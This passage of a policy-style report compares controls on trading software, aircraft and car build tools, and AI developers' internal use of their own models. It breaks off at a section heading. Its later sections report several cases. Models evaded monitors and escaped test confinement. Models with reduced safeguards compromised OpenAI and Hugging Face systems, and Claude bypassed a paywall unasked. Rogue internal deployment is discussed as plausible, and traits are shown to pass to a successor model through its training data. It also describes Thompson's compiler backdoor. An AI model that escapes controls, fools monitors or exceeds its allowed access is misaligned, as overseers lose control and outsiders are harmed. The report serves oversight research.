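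In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, an on-off switch in the software, that had once activated the old function. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

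On the morning of 1 August, any flagged order that reached the eighth server therefore started Power Peg. The server sent child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

The faulty code processed only 212 customer orders, but in about 45 minutes it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million for every minute the router ran.

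Knight had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to diagnose the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

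### The missing controls

The SEC found that Knight had violated almost every part of the market access rule:

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| A block on erroneous orders just before they reached the market | Checks earlier in the process, but none that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| A block on orders beyond a firm-wide capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares appeared, with no link to the system that sent orders |
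| Procedures to manage the risks of new and unused code | No written deployment procedure for the router and no second check |
| Procedures for serious incidents | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| A complete written description of controls | A document that was still incomplete, and partly inaccurate, a year later |
| An annual review of whether the controls worked | Reviews that did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
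| A chief executive's certification that the controls complied | A certification that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The capital limit was probably the most important of these. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades were made. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. If the $2 million limit had automatically stopped new orders, the same coding mistake might have had only minor consequences.

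The ability to cancel all unexecuted orders, which RTS 6 now requires in Europe, would not have been enough by itself for Knight, because millions of its orders had already become trades. Knight also needed to stop its router from sending more.

The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty and required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. The SEC (2013) said this was the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the accident had cost, so it probably gave Knight little additional reason to avoid another accident.

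Those reasons had not been enough before the accident, even though Knight stood to pay for most of its own mistakes. A second technician could have prevented the accident with what the SEC called "a simple double-check". Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could fail in similar ways.

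The case is also a warning about self-assessment. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with it. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, a method that could not reveal missing controls. Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said firms should look at each component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions". RTS 6 requires more people to take part in the yearly review, but they all work for the firm and can still repeat Knight's mistake if nobody asks that question.

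### Why it did not matter that the router was never sold

Knight's customers sent it orders but did not receive or operate the router. If American law had regulated trading software only when a company supplied it to someone else, it would not have covered the router. The SEC never had to consider whether Knight had supplied the router to anyone, because Knight's access to the market was enough for the rule to apply.

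The SEC chose this trigger because a firm's trading error can affect people who have no connection with the firm. When it adopted the rule, the SEC wrote that brokers should control their risks to avoid endangering other market participants, the integrity of trading or the stability of the financial system. It also said that these risks arise whenever a broker trades on an exchange, whether for customers or for itself.

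Knight's accident supports this reasoning. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some investors who traded those stocks got worse prices than they would have otherwise and others got better ones, so part of the harm to outsiders was a transfer among them rather than a loss to them all. But none had agreed to take part in a test of Knight's software. Knight also broke rules on short selling, because its router sold shares that the firm neither owned nor had arranged to borrow.

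A use trigger is also easier to enforce in trading than elsewhere. Every order goes to an exchange or another venue, which keeps its own record, so a firm cannot hide what its software did. An AI developer's internal model may leave records only on the developer's own computers.

### Where the analogy stops

Trading rules work well partly because they govern a narrow action. An order has a price, a quantity and a named security, and a computer can compare these with a limit in a fraction of a second. Firms and regulators may disagree about where to set the limit, but they can easily tell whether an order exceeds it.

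Some of what an AI agent does inside a developer can be measured in the same way. The developer could cap how much money the agent spends, how many computers it uses or how much data it sends outside the company, and block any action that exceeds the cap. These limits are worth having, but many of an agent's most important actions have no useful measure of size. An agent that rewrites a security program might introduce a serious flaw by changing one line. A limit on the number of lines changed would not prevent that, so someone would have to understand the change to catch the flaw.

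Recovering after a shutdown is also simpler in trading. After Knight shut down the router, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, but it could list them all and trade out of them at a known price. If an AI agent had spent 45 minutes changing files and permissions across a company's network, switching it off would leave the changes in place, and the company might not know which ones to reverse.

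## Tools used to build aircraft and car software

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, standards for aircraft and car software apply directly to build tools. An aircraft manufacturer may need evidence that a program works before relying on it, even if the manufacturer wrote the program itself and uses it only internally.

A faulty tool can endanger passengers by putting an error into the product or by failing to find one that is already there. A compiler, for example, translates programmers' source code into the machine code that a computer runs, and a faulty compiler may turn a correct instruction into a wrong one. If a test program reports a pass when the software has failed, the fault stays in the software and the engineers stop looking for it.

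### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means producing evidence that engineers can trust a tool for a particular job in building safety-critical software. In aviation, the standard DO-178C determines which tools need qualification, and its companion, DO-330, explains how to qualify them. The American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly developed both documents, and RTCA published them in December 2011. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the purpose of qualification from DO-178C, which is that a tool should provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the work it replaces.

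The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the two documents named in its title as one way, but not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets the law. A company that chooses this route must follow it in full and should give the FAA its evidence about tools on request. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has very similar guidance.

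Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains when a tool needs qualification. In practice, a company has to answer four questions:

1. Does it rely on the tool to meet one of the standard's objectives? If not, the tool needs no qualification.
2. Does anyone verify the tool's output independently of the tool? If so, it again needs no qualification.
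3. What could an error in the tool do to the aircraft software?
4. How bad would it be if that software failed?

These questions don't depend on who made the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software states that companies may use in-house tools, as well as commercial ones, once they have qualified them. Qualifying an in-house tool may take more work than qualifying a commercial one. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, many commercial tools come with a kit containing the evidence that the tool's developer has to provide. A company that writes its own tool has to produce this evidence itself.

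DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, classifies tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error. Criterion 3 applies if the tool could only miss an error, which is true of most test tools. Criterion 2 applies if the tool could only miss an error but the company also uses its results to justify skipping some other check.

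The answer to the fourth question is a software level, which comes from the aircraft's safety assessment:

- **Level A:** a failure could be catastrophic, typically destroying the aircraft and killing many people.
- **Level B:** a failure could be hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people or a crew that can barely cope.
- **Level C:** a failure could be major, with possible injuries or much more work for the crew.
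- **Level D:** a failure would be minor, such as a small increase in the crew's work.

Together, the criterion and the software level determine the tool qualification level (TQL):

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company also skips another check because of the tool (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
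| Miss an error (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding level, with 76 objectives. TQL-5 has 14, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that most tools are at this level.

### A code generator and a test tool

Suppose a company is writing the software that moves an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. A failure could destroy the aircraft, so the software is level A. The company's engineers draw the control logic as diagrams, and an in-house code generator turns them into source code, which nobody compares with the diagrams.

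DO-178C requires a company to verify that its source code matches the design. Here the company relies on the generator to ensure this, and no one verifies the output, which becomes part of the aircraft software. If the generator occasionally replaced a plus sign with a minus, the elevators could move the wrong way. The generator therefore meets criterion 1 at level A, and the company must qualify it at TQL-1.

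This is almost as much work as developing level A software. The company has to specify what it needs the generator to do, document the design, and test the generator thoroughly, including with abnormal input. It also has to check that the generator works on the computers its engineers will use. If it later changes the generator or those computers, it must analyse the effects.

Alternatively, engineers can review all the generated code against the diagrams, and the generator then needs no qualification. This is probably cheaper for a small program that the company writes once. If the diagrams change every week, the engineers must repeat much of the review each time, and qualification becomes more attractive.

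Suppose the company also uses a tool that runs tests on the elevator software and reports which ones pass. The tool cannot change the software, but it could report a pass for a test that failed. If nobody confirms its results, it meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. The company must show that the tool does what the company needs, but doesn't have to provide evidence about how the developer built it.

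The gap between 76 objectives for a code generator and 14 for a test tool is large, given that both work on the same software. It makes some sense, because a code generator can create a dangerous fault by itself, while a test tool can do harm only by missing a mistake someone has already made. But a test tool that always misses the same type of mistake could let many of them through.

The company might also test the diagrams thoroughly, then argue that it needn't verify the code because a qualified generator produced it. Rapita Systems gives this as a typical case for criterion 2, under which the test tool must be qualified at TQL-4 instead of TQL-5 for level A software. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on successive checks to catch errors, and the company is now removing one of them. It must therefore describe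 everything the tool does, give some detail of its architecture and verify that it works as described. If it can't, it may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep verifying the code.

### The method for cars

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, covers tools. A company first determines the **tool impact**, which is whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or let one go undetected. If neither is possible, the tool needs no qualification.

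If the tool could have such an impact, the company estimates the chance that it would prevent or detect the tool's error. This determines the tool confidence level (TCL):

| Chance of preventing or detecting the tool's error | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Low | TCL3 | Needed, with stronger evidence |

A high level means that the company needs a lot of confidence in the tool, but the name can be misread as meaning that the tool has already been shown to be reliable. Level 3 is for users who trust a tool without verifying all its results, according to a document on the wiki of Eclipse, an open-source software foundation.

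A tool that generates braking software would be at TCL3 if nobody checked its code, but could drop to TCL1 if reviews and tests were very likely to expose its errors. An unchecked tool for testing the same software could also be at TCL3, because ISO 26262 sets the confidence level without distinguishing between tools that insert errors and tools that miss them. Aviation does make that distinction, so it would put the two tools at opposite ends of its scale.

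The severity of a failure matters later, when the company chooses how to qualify the tool. For less critical software, the company may cite the tool's record in earlier projects or assess the developer's process for building it. For the most critical software, ISO 26262 favours testing the tool directly or developing it to a safety standard.

### Checking the output instead of the tool

A central rule in both aviation and car standards is that a company has less need to qualify a tool, and often no need at all, if an independent check would catch the tool's errors. This is why most aircraft projects can use an ordinary compiler without qualifying it. Engineers test the compiled program, and those tests would normally reveal a compiler error.

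The argument is similar to the one for exempting drug discovery software, whose suggestions must pass clinical trials. The main difference is that the aircraft company usually does the checking itself, although the aviation authority can examine the evidence.

The rule works only if the check covers what the tool did. An engineer can check generated code by reading it, but can't confirm that software passed 4,000 tests just by reading the test report. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, someone must independently confirm the activity that the tool replaced, which for a test tool may mean running the tests again.

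Companies sometimes use two different tools for the same job and compare the results. Pothon cautions that this usually does not replace qualification. It changes the company's process, so the company must reassess whether each tool needs qualification and at what level. Two tools can also share a fault, especially if their developers relied on the same components or misread the same specification.

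A company that uses one tool to build or check another needs a reason to trust the first tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009* confirms that for a tool from TQL-1 to TQL-4, companies must also qualify the tools used to develop or verify it, unless someone checks those tools' output.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how hard it is to get to the bottom of this chain in a lecture published in 1984. Most people assume that they can find out what a program does by reading its source code. Thompson explained how a compiler could defeat them:

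1. Someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles a login program. The login program's source code looks normal, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the alteration.
2. The compiler is itself a program, and programmers use the existing version to compile the next one. The saboteur therefore adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler.
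3. The saboteur compiles this version once, then deletes both alterations from the source code.

The source code of both programs no longer contains the alterations, but the compiled compiler still does, and it passes them on to every new version that programmers build with it. The same argument applies to any tool that helps to make its own replacement, including an AI model that helps to build its successor.

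Intruders at SolarWinds successfully carried out a related attack. They replaced a source file while the company's software was being built and then restored the original, so a review of the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

DO-178C offers some protection because companies must test the compiled program as well as review its source code. For level A software, they must also account for any machine code added by the compiler that they cannot trace to the source. But engineers design their tests around what the software should do, so they would be unlikely to find a hidden function activated by a secret password. Tool qualification mainly protects against accidental errors rather than the kind of sabotage Thompson described.

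The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a countermeasure. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compilation is repeatable, this should produce an exact copy of it, so any difference is a reason to investigate. This is another independent check, and it fails if the saboteur has also altered the second compiler in the same way.

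### AI coding assistants

Engineers at aircraft companies already use AI to write software. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes Code Assistant, one of more than 70 generative AI applications for its employees, and reports that it cuts work from days to moments. Under DO-178C, a company could use such an assistant for flight software without qualifying the tool if the company verified the code as thoroughly as code from a human programmer.

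EASA takes the same position on AI tools in general. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a company relies on the output for safety without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Qualifying a coding assistant would be difficult. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from a workshop on open-source software in safety-critical systems, describes AI's variable output as a poor fit for a process that depends on predictability. Even a company that freezes the model and fixes its settings won't know how the assistant would respond to a slightly reworded request.

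A more serious obstacle is that nobody can fully specify what the assistant should do. For an ordinary code generator, a company can define which lines of code it should produce for each symbol in a diagram, then test whether it does. The company can't do this for a tool meant to write suitable code for whatever an engineer asks. EASA recognizes that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be similarly hard to describe fully through requirements.

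*Generating Automotive Code* (2025), which proposes a framework for writing safety-critical car software with language models, compares models by their results on general programming tests. These scores are useful for choosing a model, but even if a model gets 90 percent of the tasks right, an engineer still doesn't know whether a particular function it wrote is correct.

An AI test tool might have a better chance of qualifying, because TQL-5 requires no evidence about how the developer built it. But the company would still have to show that the tool finds the errors it should, and ELISA questions whether anyone can estimate how many errors an AI tool would miss or wrongly report.

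ELISA concludes that companies need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. This applies the independent-check rule again, so it depends on how well the human checks. EASA warns that a human in the loop is not enough by itself, partly because people may trust a system too much. If an AI assistant writes in minutes what once took days, reviewers will also have to slow it down or read less carefully.

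*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) compares code that five AI systems wrote to calculate a checksum, a value that shows whether data have changed in transit. It argues that companies must check such code against standards like MISRA C++, a set of rules for writing critical software in C++. Other software can do much of this checking, but code can follow every style rule and still calculate the wrong thing.

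Formal proof can catch more of these errors because it shows mathematically that code meets a written specification for every possible input, not only those that engineers thought to test. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* promotes a product that combines AI-written code with such proofs. This approach is promising because the company can qualify the proof software, which behaves predictably, instead of the AI. But a proof does not catch errors in the specification, so code that moves the elevators the wrong way can pass if the specification requires that movement.

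### New standards for AI

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They mainly concern AI that assists people or works with them, such as a system that advises a pilot. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they leave generative AI for a later extension. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the consultation had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. On 3 June 2026, EASA also proposed a new version of its broader AI guidance, which covers more techniques and more automated systems, and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

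In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as one of the agency's projects for 2024 to 2027. Some of these tools would help with certification itself. Ryan reports that the finalists in an EASA competition included Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification and compliance requirements. Such a tool doesn't write flight software, but it could miss a requirement, so a company would again have to decide whether someone else should check the tool's work.

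The standards bodies are also developing standards for AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, and a draft of ISO 22440, a more general standard on AI and functional safety. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. For aviation, ELISA reported in June that a new AI standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due by the end of 2026.

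The revision of DO-330 itself will take longer. EUROCAE's WG-117 is targeting 30 June 2029 for the European edition. Companies that want to use AI coding assistants before then will mostly have to rely on checking the output.

### Harm outside the product

Tool qualification protects the people who fly in the aircraft or ride in the car. It does not address harm a tool causes while engineers use it. This omission was reasonable when the two industries developed their methods, because a compiler reads some files, writes others and stops.

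An AI agent can also cause harm that checking its code does not prevent. Suppose an aircraft company lets an agent write flight software and gives it access to the company's network. While it works, the agent deletes another team's records, sends confidential designs to an outside server and breaks into a supplier's computers. Its code is excellent, and engineers verify every line. Under DO-178C the agent needs no qualification because the independent check protects the aircraft from its errors, but that check does not protect the supplier.

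Other laws may apply to the break-in, but they do not require the company to assess the agent as a tool beforehand. Both standards also apply only where there is a safety-critical product. An AI developer that makes neither aircraft nor cars would have no reason to consult either standard if it gave the same agent to its own engineers.

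## How AI developers use their own models

An aircraft company that gives its engineers an AI agent must fit it into an existing certification process. AI developers have no equivalent process, and they give their agents more varied work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sorts the tasks the company's researchers give coding agents into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code. By August researchers were using them more in every phase, and much more to monitor training runs and troubleshoot technical problems, but still very little for high-level planning.

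### What the models do and what access they need

An agent that writes code needs access to the company's existing code, a machine to test its changes on and a way to submit them. It doesn't need the power to put them into use. *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged.

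An agent needs more access to run experiments, because an experiment in AI research usually means training or testing a model, and the agent must be able to start jobs on the company's chips. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

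The access an AI agent needs to monitor a training run depends on what it should do when something goes wrong. An agent that only reads logs and raises an alarm doesn't need permission to change anything, but one that also restarts failed runs overnight needs control over one of the company's most expensive processes.

Operations work can require broad access. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes another case at Anthropic, in which Claude repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy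 the fix, a step bank examiners would recognize as keeping a human "in the loop."

A model needs almost no access to generate training data, since it only writes text and the company decides how to use that text. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used an unreleased model it calls Model 2 "heavily" for data generation, coding and agentic work. Ranking these uses by access alone would put data generation last, although it may shape the next model more than the others do.

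### How much work the agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) has the most detailed current figures. The table combines them with one figure from the company's September study.

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without human help on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
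| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of training-run checks but failed at 75 percent of complex inference coding tasks, which involve writing the software that runs finished models. Agents are therefore much more reliable at a job that may need only read access than at one that changes an important system.

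In its September study, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had done what the researcher asked, and estimated how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Using one AI system to grade another's work is a weakness. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to ask for.

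The spending figures are what an outside customer would pay for the same use, probably more than it costs OpenAI. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson calculates a growth rate that fits the rise in the table.

Each researcher's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours a day combined, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. This matters for safety because nobody can closely watch four agents while doing their own job. In the September study, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

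Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The two companies' percentages are not comparable because they measure different things.

A small pilot by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, avoids some of these problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes how METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, then gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that the newer model helps more on that task, but the pilot didn't measure how much either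 model helps compared with having no AI.

### How long staff use a model before the public can

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its public announcement, and during that time they used it for their work as well as testing it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

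OpenAI's Astra may have had a similar interval. Agent spending at the company rose steeply in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that employees gained access then to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company was still explaining its safeguards on 1 September, so if he is right, staff had the model for about a month or more.

Some models are never released. Anthropic told Axios in August that it had no plans to release Model 2 and that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

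### Checks before and during internal use

OpenAI divides its safety measures into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models in isolated environments during research. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, and closely monitors their behaviour. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. Such a switch would have helped Knight Capital, but software can do a lot in 35 seconds, and someone must first notice the problem.

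OpenAI restricts internal use of its models as well as their release. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it confined the model to research environments with higher security. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for success.) Restricting one model can therefore make that model safer without slowing the company's research much.

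OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, is still an aspiration.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover its internal models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 report that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. METR has reviewed parts of two of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's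 Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR's work at Anthropic is close to the effective challenge that bank supervisors ask for, but METR cannot force a change. It has the competence and, for the most part, the independence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of the company's models. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions. Developers have some legal reporting duties, but none of these gives METR the standing of a bank examiner.

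### Monitoring is getting harder

Monitoring matters more than almost any other safeguard in internal deployment, because the agents have real access and no outside customer will notice if they misbehave. A company typically has one AI model review the actions another takes and the reasoning it writes as it works.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests that told models to escape from weak confinement, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence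 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

The tests measured what models can do when told to, so they are not evidence that models often try to escape in ordinary work. But a company that relies on monitoring needs it to work on the rare occasion when a model does try, and the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The institute also tested the models before deployment. If that means before public release, a company's own staff may have been using a model for weeks by the time the institute sees it.

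Monitoring systems can also have more ordinary faults. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, though METR has not verified this.

### Agents that act against the company or outsiders

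The strongest evidence for this risk comes from OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes internal cybersecurity tests run with the models' safeguards reduced to see what they could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments.

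A hacking test with reduced safeguards may tell us little about a model that fixes bugs, but models have also overstepped in more routine work. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says that Claude did not access individual voters' records. The harm was small but fell on someone outside the company.

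Agents that kept running without anyone's knowledge would be more worrying. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" version of such a rogue deployment. This conclusion is about what could happen and doesn't mean that any agent had done so.

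### Flaws that pass to the next model

An AI model that writes training data and code for its successor could pass on a flaw much as Thompson's compiler did, but without anyone intending it.

A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed one way this could happen. They made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a copy of the original model on these numbers, and the copy became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the second model had a different starting point. This limits the danger, but a developer's successive models may share a starting point. However, the experiment trained each model on the output of just one other, while a frontier developer mixes data from many sources and tests the result.

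When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the check is less independent than it looks, because writer and reviewer can share a flaw, just as two aircraft tools with shared components can share a fault. The review still seems useful, since Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the fair comparison is with fallible human reviewers. But humans and models tend to miss different bugs, so a company that replaced human review altogether would lose a way to catch the ones models miss.

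People still contribute many of the important ideas. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Theft

A thief who copies an internal model may get a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, and the developer cannot take it back. The risk is greatest for models with dangerous skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

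There is less public evidence of theft than of misbehaving agents. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from copying its abilities by training their own model on its answers. However, the file that contains the model could still be stolen from the company's servers, and each employee or agent with broad access is another possible way in.

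### Research that outsiders cannot follow

If AI speeds up AI research enough, regulators and other outsiders may learn about a new ability only after the company has started using it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

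The evidence is far from conclusive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A debate that Kwa, a METR researcher, started on the forum LessWrong helps explain why. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI has not sped up the other necessary work, an engineer could finish only twice as many projects even if coding took no time. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers are writing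 a lot of code they would once have skipped, some of it less valuable.

But even a modest acceleration is hard for outsiders to track if the company controls the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a smaller discrepancy. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a similar figure with less confidence, putting its central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

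### Power from exclusive use

A company with sole access to the best model could use it to out-research its rivals, find flaws in other people's software or influence politics. Anthropic imagines a future in which AI lets a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

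This risk has the least direct evidence, because the known achievements are ones the companies chose to publish. The main reason to doubt it is competition, since an advantage that lasts two months before a rival catches up gives a company much less power than one that lasts two years. Anthropic also said in August that Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been earlier in the year. Relying on this would be unwise, because a company's lead could grow if its models speed up its own research, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

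### What employees told Axios

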